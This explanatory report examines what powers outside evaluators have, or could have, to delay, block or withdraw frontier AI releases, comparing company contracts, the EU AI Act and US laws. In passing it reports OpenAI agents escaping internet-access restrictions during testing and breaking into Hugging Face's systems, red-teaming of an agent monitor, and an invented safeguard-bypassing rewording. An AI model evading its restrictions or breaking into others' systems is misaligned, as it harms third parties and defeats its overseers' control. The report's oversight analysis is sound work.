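# Veto and withdrawal rights for external evaluators of frontier AI releases

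## What powers can an outside evaluator have over an AI release?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Developers test these models for dangerous abilities before release, and many also let outsiders test them. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that runs such tests or reviews the developer's safety work. Examples include METR, a nonprofit, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks. The US and British governments also have their own testing bodies.

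Outside evaluators may test a model, but so far they have had little power to stop its release. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), an outsider at most laboratories "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". The changes in autumn 2026 mainly affected evaluators' access. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. A METR team had started on those terms by mid-October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed with four assessors in November, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the deal fell short of the promise. A veto would go further than access, because it would let an evaluator prevent a release and the developer could not override that decision alone.

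### From training to general release

During the long training run for a frontier model, the developer saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints, and can test any of them. Company staff are usually the first to use the finished model. They use it to write code and run experiments, often as agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The developer may then give chosen organisations limited access. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* counted roughly 100 approved organisations at this stage of a US government review process, with no published selection criteria.

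General release comes last. A developer can sell access to a model that runs on computers it controls, which lets it switch the model off later. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which lets anyone keep a copy and run it.

Outside testing has mostly happened late in this sequence. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), evaluators typically query a checkpoint remotely through a software interface before deployment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

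By the time an outsider sees a model, the company's staff and agents may have been using it for weeks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that harm can arise even when a developer never deploys a model externally. This happened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models got round the restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A veto over release would not have prevented this, because it did not involve a release. Evaluators have begun to look at this earlier stage. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking parts of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. The exercise was a pilot and covered a narrow range of activity.

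### What evaluators evaluate

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get the most out of it. For GPT-5, outside teams tested abilities including offensive hacking, planning laboratory biology work and deceiving overseers. Teams working on cyber and biological risks tested models both with and without safety measures, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testing without them matters because a model that refuses a request may still be able to fulfil it.

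A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections hold when someone tries to defeat them. Developers usually run safeguard tests after capability tests, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers. If capability tests show that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

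An outside evaluator may review the developer's risk report without testing the model. In the report, the company argues that its model is safe enough, and the reviewer checks that argument for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. OpenAI arranged a similar review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published. Its staff had retrained the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, and outside reviewers criticised the method. Few organisations outside the large laboratories could have repeated the experiment.

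Each kind of evaluation gives a different reason to stop a release. A high score on a capability test is a weak reason by itself, because the model may have good safeguards. A broken safeguard is a more specific reason, and often one the developer can fix. An adverse review of a risk report shows only that the developer has not shown its model to be safe, and whether that is enough to hold a release depends on who has the burden of proof. If evaluators could stop a release only for demonstrated danger, an adverse review would have no effect.

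### Who could decide

Most discussion of "giving evaluators a veto" conflates assessing a model with deciding whether it can be released. The evaluator could do both, but a government or the developer's board could make the decision instead.

The decision to release a model currently lies with its developer. OpenAI describes outside assessments as helping to inform its deployment decisions, and the Frontier Model Forum uses similar language. Of twelve published company safety policies, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies hedge significant steps such as a pause with words like "as appropriate", and that it is not clear who makes the final decision or holds a veto.

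In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power. The government could then block or reverse a release based on that assessment, but only for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up those dangers. Charnock and colleagues would keep the decision inside the company for as long as possible. A serious concern would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar oversight body, and to government only if those had failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to a full evaluator's veto. They want an independent team inside each laboratory, led by someone who does not report to the chief executive and can halt any action on a short, published list. A contract would create this power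 and a statute would later secure it.

### The powers in order of strength

Strength here means how little the developer can do about it.

1. Advise. The evaluator reports privately and the developer does as it thinks best.
2. Publish without permission. The evaluator can tell the public what it found. Contracts can withhold this power, and the excerpts that OpenAI has released require its written approval before publication.
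3. Refuse or retract an opinion. The evaluator declines to sign, or takes back what it signed earlier. This has force only where a regulator, insurer or customer insists on the opinion. Brundage and colleagues would make some retraction automatic, with audit findings lapsing once their key assumptions stop holding.
4. Refer. The evaluator sends a formal report to an authority that can itself issue a stop order, meaning a binding government order that suspends or restricts a model.
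5. Delay. The evaluator can hold a release for a fixed time, for instance to finish a test.
6. Block. This is the veto, and the release stays off until the evaluator, or someone else with authority over the matter, lifts it.
7. Force a model's withdrawal. The power reaches models already in use.

The order is only rough. A referral to an agency that answers within a day can matter more than a two-day delay, and a published finding may drive away customers who would never hear of a confidential referral. But the list divides sharply after referral, because delay, blocking and forced withdrawal let the evaluator act directly instead of producing information for others to act on. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same distinction when they compare embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who can move from a question to a warning to an order and can freeze a product.

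### Two things called withdrawal

"Withdrawal" can refer to the model or to the evaluator. Model withdrawal takes a released model out of use, either for everyone or only for some users or functions. For example, a developer might switch off a model's hacking abilities for the general public but keep them for vetted security firms. Model withdrawal works when the developer runs the model on its own service. Once the weights are public, a withdrawal order can stop the developer from distributing more copies but can do little about copies already distributed.

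Evaluator withdrawal means that an evaluator leaves an engagement, or retracts or refuses to give its opinion, in a way that others can see. An evaluator cannot warn anyone by resigning if a confidentiality clause keeps the resignation secret. Charnock and colleagues discuss a contract term that would let the developer suppress the findings but require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement. Outsiders could then notice that a report never appeared, but they could not tell whether the evaluator or the developer was responsible.

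If a law required a current evaluator's opinion to keep a model on the market, an evaluator who retracted its opinion would trigger the model's withdrawal.

### Five features of a right to stop

Calling something a veto leaves most of its content open. Five features settle it.

These powers differ in who can trigger them, which may be one evaluator, any of several, or a majority. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements. When there are several evaluators, a rule that any one of them can stop a release is far stricter than a rule that two must agree.

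A veto or withdrawal right must specify which dangers trigger it and what standard of evidence applies. The list of dangers can be very specific. The FRONTIER bill, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in its definition of catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The standard of evidence is harder to write. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets danger through.

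Someone has to settle in advance whether a model is released or held if the evaluator does not decide in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a US proposal for mandatory government testing before release in which the testing agency cannot block deployment and the developer may release the model if the agency misses its deadline. It concluded that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the agency has enough staff to keep up. Tech Policy Press argued in favor of the same default, on the grounds that a review without a deadline lets a government hold a model back indefinitely without giving a reason.

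How long does a stop last? Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend.

An evaluator's power to stop a release depends on who can override the stop and whether they have to disclose it. The same paper proposes a fast appeal and a published record of every override, with the name of the person responsible and the reason. If the developer's chief executive can override a stop alone, the evaluator can only give advice and delay the release.

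### One invented release under four rules

Suppose a company has used a new model internally for six weeks. An outside evaluator has ten days to test it, with and without its safeguards, and the company plans to start selling access on day 11. On day 8, the version without safeguards breaks into a simulated company network in 4 of 20 attempts, which the company's previous model never did. The version with safeguards refuses the task until a tester finds a rewording that gets past the safeguards in 2 of 20 attempts. The company's engineers reply, fairly, that the simulated network was easier than a real one. The evaluator would need three more weeks to build a harder one.

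All the facts stay the same in what follows. Only the evaluator's power changes.

| | Advice | Publication | Referral | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can trigger it | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator files, agency decides | Evaluator |
| On what finding | Any concern | Any finding it can support | Credible evidence of a listed danger | Credible evidence of a listed danger |
| If nobody acts by day 10 | Release | Release | Release | Release |
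| How long a stop lasts | No stop | No stop | 30 days, if the agency orders one | 30 days |
| Who can override | Developer | Developer | The agency, or a court | An independent panel, with written reasons |

If the evaluator can only advise, it sends a memo on day 9. The company's head of safety reads it, has engineers block the rewording, and releases the model on day 11. That may be the right decision, but nobody outside the two organisations can tell.

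If the evaluator has the power to publish, it posts its results on day 10 but leaves out the rewording, which attackers could use. The company can still release on day 11, but the "4 of 20" result will be in the news and customers will be asking about it. The company may choose to postpone instead.

Under referral, the evaluator files its report on day 9 and has no further role. The agency then has two days to consider a technical dispute about how realistic a network is. It could order a 30-day pause, or let the release go ahead without the hacking functions. If it hasn't reached a view by day 10, the model is released anyway, with the evaluator's warning on file.

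Of the four powers, only the veto lets the evaluator itself ensure that the model isn't released on day 11. The 30 days are enough to build the harder network and rerun the test. Meanwhile, the company can appeal to the panel, so someone other than the people who raised the alarm hears its engineers' objection. The company can keep using the model internally throughout, because this veto covers only release.

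Now suppose the worrying result arrives on day 12 instead of day 8. The evaluator can no longer use its veto to stop the release, because the default rule released the model on day 11. Only the power to force a withdrawal would help, and this evaluator doesn't have it. If the default had been to wait, the model would still be inside the company on day 12, even if the evaluator was late and had no veto.

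## What power do evaluators have under their agreements with developers?

No terms that developers and evaluators had made public by late November 2026 let an evaluator delay or block a release. Most evaluators could only advise. At least two, METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI, could publish without the developer approving the whole report, and they got those terms only in October and November.

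### Government testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, has voluntary testing agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in 2026. By then, according to The Next Web, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that have never been publicly available. Developers often gave it versions with weaker safeguards so its staff could test whether the models would help with biological weapons, automate hacking or act as agents that might be hard to control.

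These agreements are weaker than contracts. A company can leave at any time, and it could legally decline to submit a dangerous model and release it anyway. CAISI has no authority to delay or block a release, and it can't force a company to hand over information. The Next Web argues that its influence comes from reputation and from the threat of legislation if companies refuse to take part. That threat is weak while the US administration says it prefers light regulation. On the ordered list of powers, CAISI can advise. Sending it a worrying result would not count as a referral in the sense used here because, although CAISI is a government office, it can't issue a stop order.

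The UK AI Security Institute also tests models before release. It and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to build new ones or rerun a test that went wrong. The evaluator in the invented example needed three more weeks to build a harder network.

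### What better access would change

Outside evaluators can often only send prompts to a model and read its answers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose three access levels so that companies, evaluators and governments can describe evaluators' access in the same terms.

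| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minimal information | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
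| AL3, "white-box" | See all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

The information can include the company's own test results, its training data and details of its safeguards. These help an evaluator find what the company has overlooked and check its claims.

Suppose a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. A tester with AL1 access who tries 20 times has about a 2% chance of seeing it. A tester who can read the model's probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. A tester who can retrain the model can also bring out abilities it seemed to lack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues expect broader access to reduce misses, and more time and resources to reduce false alarms as well.

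None of this would let an evaluator stop a release, but it matters for whether an evaluator should have that power. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation, which would be true of every release if the evaluator had a veto. An evaluator with a veto and only AL1 access would make a major decision on limited evidence.

Testing time is more directly connected to the power to delay. Evaluation periods range from less than a week to more than 20 business days, and the longer ones can interfere with a release schedule. A guaranteed testing period would in effect give evaluators a power to delay only if the developer had to wait until it ended. The access levels describe what evaluators get but don't require developers to wait.

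Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator can work out parts of a model's design from its output probabilities, and one that can retrain the model and study its safeguards learns how to get round them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures other industries use, such as temporary accounts and on-site rooms for reading documents.

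### What evaluators can say before a release

OpenAI's outside testers sign confidentiality agreements. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information broadly, to include the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement. They also require OpenAI's written approval for publications. One excerpt relaxes this rule for noncommercial research on a publicly available version. The restrictions are therefore tightest before release, when a warning could still affect the release decision.

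The same wording makes it difficult for an evaluator to refer a concern to a government agency. An evaluator may disclose confidential information if a law or court order requires it, but it must try to limit the disclosure and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The excerpts contain no exception for voluntary referrals, so the evaluator would apparently need OpenAI's consent unless some other law protected it.

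OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Evaluators have published several reports after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo's on an earlier model, o1. But outsiders can't tell how many reports, if any, OpenAI has refused to approve.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by covering the cost of using its models. It says payment never depends on the results, and some assessors decline it. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR's funding comes from individuals, foundations and public bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months. With this funding, METR does not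 risk losing a developer's fees, but it still needs the developer's permission to see anything.

METR's position has become more formal. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had at first only piloted "informal" testing procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and it wanted formal arrangements with commitments on access. By 2026 it was reviewing Anthropic's risk reports with access to non-public material. It received the unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and promised to publish an updated review if changes to the public version affected its opinions (METR, 2026). For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

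An evaluator that can publish an updated review can publicly retract an opinion. But Anthropic doesn't need METR's opinion to sell a model, so a retraction would affect Anthropic mainly through publicity.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting an ongoing team of them. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess whether its models and training processes produce AI that behaves as intended. Outsiders currently see only what the company selects. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

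Amodei would leave the decision to stop a release to the government, not to embedded evaluators. The evaluators would make it possible to check whether companies keep their promises. For instance, if companies agreed to limit the pace of development, each would want to know that the others were complying.

Sam Altman quickly made the same promise for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over publications, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators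 at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

#### Anthropic's terms

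Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR may also work for other companies, but it says it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The six can't share confidential information even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues can't see the team's work.

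METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the agreement sets in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the withheld text.

Most evaluators at Anthropic will start with less power. The company is developing three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Those in the top tier, including METR, also get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic decides who moves up. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio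 more access and publication rights after the current review, so SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to expand its rights.

#### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, each on a particular subject. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. Apollo has a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

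Apollo will publish two reports. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

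This last rule matters most for problems that nobody wrote down. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, and no document mentioned it, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Readers would then learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in the same article that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation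 exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Four sets of terms compare as follows.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers under OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Unreleased models, in some cases with fewer safeguards | OpenAI must approve in writing | Advise |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve | Advise |
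| METR at Anthropic | Similar to the company's own risk assessors | No approval, but narrow redactions | Publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and records, plus approved staff | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say | Publish |

Charnock and colleagues' paper on embedded assessments recommends continuous access for evaluators and a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would see anything they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes much closer to this than Apollo's four months at OpenAI. The paper also recommends that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. That would give evaluators some leverage without a veto, because the public would see if a company ignored their recommendations.

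### Who chooses the evaluator?

A week after Anthropic announced its terms, Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether the company's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's right to publish is a good reason to think it might, since Anthropic can no longer simply suppress an unwelcome conclusion. But Anthropic still chose METR, and the developer's choice of reviewer is one of the main worries experts raised with Reuters.

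Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Two large differences are that a bank doesn't pick its examiners and that their regulator can give the bank orders. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs added in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while six people at a frontier laboratory could spend most of their time just keeping up with its documents. He considered the arrangement a real step but still a pilot, and said the test is whether the team grows as the models become more capable. That seems right, although six people with a narrow set of questions can still find a lot.

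Some of the other evaluators have closer commercial ties. The AI Evaluator Forum argues that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses, and that a frontier company should not own or govern it. Anthropic also requires its evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it. But one of them, Faculty, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards. That seems to conflict with the Forum's condition on other business. It gives readers less reason to trust Faculty's judgement on whether Anthropic's safeguards are good enough, though its technical work may be excellent.

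Goodfire's position at OpenAI raises a similar problem. It studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which is some evidence of independence. Even if Goodfire is independent, helping a company improve its models is a different job from telling the public whether they are safe.

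A law could take some of these choices away from developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) includes embedded evaluators among five elements he wants in AI legislation. If the law required them, a company couldn't simply end the arrangement after a bad report. The evaluators would still need further power to stop a release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary. Among other things, the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

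The words "auditor or evaluator" cover very different jobs. An auditor could check whether a company followed its written procedures without testing a model, and an evaluator could test the model without looking at the procedures. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality.

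Desai discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Her remedies include minimum qualifications, independent quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation, all of which would tend to favour firms like hers over small research groups. Her criticism of the wording still holds, because a company can apparently satisfy the accord with a few assessments whose scope it helped to set. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible, though he thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge.

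According to Desai, the developer's staff address the risks that reviewers find, and an independent committee of its board oversees the response. The developer then decides whether to restrict the release. The accord's reviewer can therefore advise, but any further power depends on the contract it signs.

### What outsiders have changed

Evaluators can still influence a company that is free to ignore them. OpenAI's clearest example is the several-week outside review of its worst-case tests on gpt-oss. In response, OpenAI changed how it retrained the model for those tests. It also published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

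That is useful, and the published reasons let outsiders judge the company's response. The reviewers changed how OpenAI tested the model, but OpenAI doesn't report that they delayed the release or changed what it released. Its account of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 is similar. Specialists tested a version of the model that answers any request on biological scenarios, and scored how much it would help a novice. OpenAI included their scores in its overall assessment before launch, but it doesn't describe what it would have done without them.

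Outsiders may have had more influence after something went wrong. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

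Even so, Amodei, who heads a rival company, cites METR's account of the attack in the essay that committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. He gives the attack as one of two reasons he now wants to slow AI development. METR could investigate and publish, but it had no power to give either company an order. The evaluators arrived only after the agents had broken into another company's systems.

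## Which laws in force allow a model to be blocked or withdrawn, and does withdrawal work?

Laws that provide a power to stop a model give it to governments, not outside evaluators. The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. China's internet regulator approves chatbots before the public can use them. The United States has no AI-specific federal statute that provides either power. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide within hours. Under these laws, evaluators' findings matter only if they can prompt a government to act.

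### The EU AI Act

The AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and adds more for those whose models have "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has systemic risk. Providers of such models must test them, try to break their safeguards, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

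The process of withdrawing a model can start with an alert. A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The Commission may then investigate, but it doesn't have to.

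A qualified alert is a referral, because it goes to an authority that can order a model off the market, but only the panel can file one. An evaluator such as METR or Apollo could send its findings to the panel and hope the panel acted on them, though a confidentiality clause might forbid sharing them. Companies that build products on someone else's model are in a somewhat better position, because Article 89 lets them file a complaint that the provider has broken the rules.

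Next, the Commission gathers evidence. It can demand documents under Article 91. If those aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this work, including members of the panel, and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through a software interface or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine.

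This gives an appointed expert much firmer access than a contract does. METR sees what Anthropic has agreed to show it, whereas the Commission can fine a company that refuses its experts access. The experts only advise, and the Commission decides what to do with their results.

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

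The Commission can require a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't repeat this condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could recall a model without evaluating it first. It would still have to show that the recall was necessary and appropriate, and the company could challenge it in court. Article 94 also gives companies procedural rights, normally including at least ten working days to respond before a decision, unless the matter is too urgent. A company can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

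The EU's power is mainly to withdraw a model after release. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission as able to evaluate models before release, but these articles don't require a company to wait for the result. In the invented release from earlier, an evaluator found a way past a model's safeguards on day 8, and the company planned to release on day 11. Three days is very little time for the panel to agree on an alert, the AI Office to consult the member states' representatives and the Commission to obtain access. Unless the Commission treated the case as an emergency, it could not act before the model was on sale.

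So far, the Commission seems to have used only the first of these powers. The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mondaq reports that the Office asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab 48 instead links the replies from more than 30 companies to safety and security, so it is unclear how many companies have had to answer safety questions.

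No panel alert, Commission evaluation or withdrawal request was publicly known by early December. Nobody outside the Commission can yet say how long the later steps would take, or how alarming a finding would have to be to trigger them.

### What the EU's code of practice asks of evaluators

Companies can show that they meet their duties under the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Under the code's safety chapter, a company should have qualified outsiders evaluate a model with systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests.

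The company can do without outside evaluators in two cases, if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it should allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The company also sends the AI Office a report on the model, including any reports by external evaluators or an explanation of why there were none. An evaluator's finding can therefore reach the regulator even if the evaluator has no right to send it. But the company generally submits the report around the time of launch, so the regulator has little chance to act beforehand.

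The code commits signatories not to go ahead with a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, and it lists withdrawal among the possible responses. The company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable. If an evaluator thinks the risk is unacceptable and the company disagrees, the company can release the model and explain its reasoning to the AI Office.

### State laws in the United States

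The state laws work mainly through disclosure, audits and penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

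SB 53 gives neither the state nor an evaluator the power to block a release. An evaluator's finding could still have legal consequences, because the law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If an evaluator showed a company that its safeguards didn't work, and the company then told the public that they did, the evaluator's report would be evidence against the company. That might make a company more careful about its claims.

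The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying frontier models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and an evaluator's report would have been obvious evidence. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's, it requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports.

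Illinois SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028, but a duty to undergo an audit doesn't by itself give the auditor any say over a release. Annual audits also fit poorly with how often companies release models. If an auditor finished in January and the company released a new model in March, the next audit might come ten months after the public had started using it. Audits could reveal that a company routinely ignored its own safety procedures, but they are a poor way to catch one dangerous model.

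Two other California bills concern who evaluates AI. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let private bodies certify AI models, and certification would help a developer defend itself against lawsuits over harm. Revoking a certificate would remove that legal protection but leave the model on the market. Some companies would then withdraw the model, and others would accept the risk of lawsuits.

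### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that set up a voluntary federal review. Agencies were to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

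An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days for review, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The length matters less than it would under a mandatory scheme because companies can decline to take part. Government testers who find something alarming on day 29 can tell the company, but the order doesn't let them extend the review or stop the launch.

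Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. But the clause doesn't prohibit an agency from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact. The Commerce Department relied on such authority ten days later.

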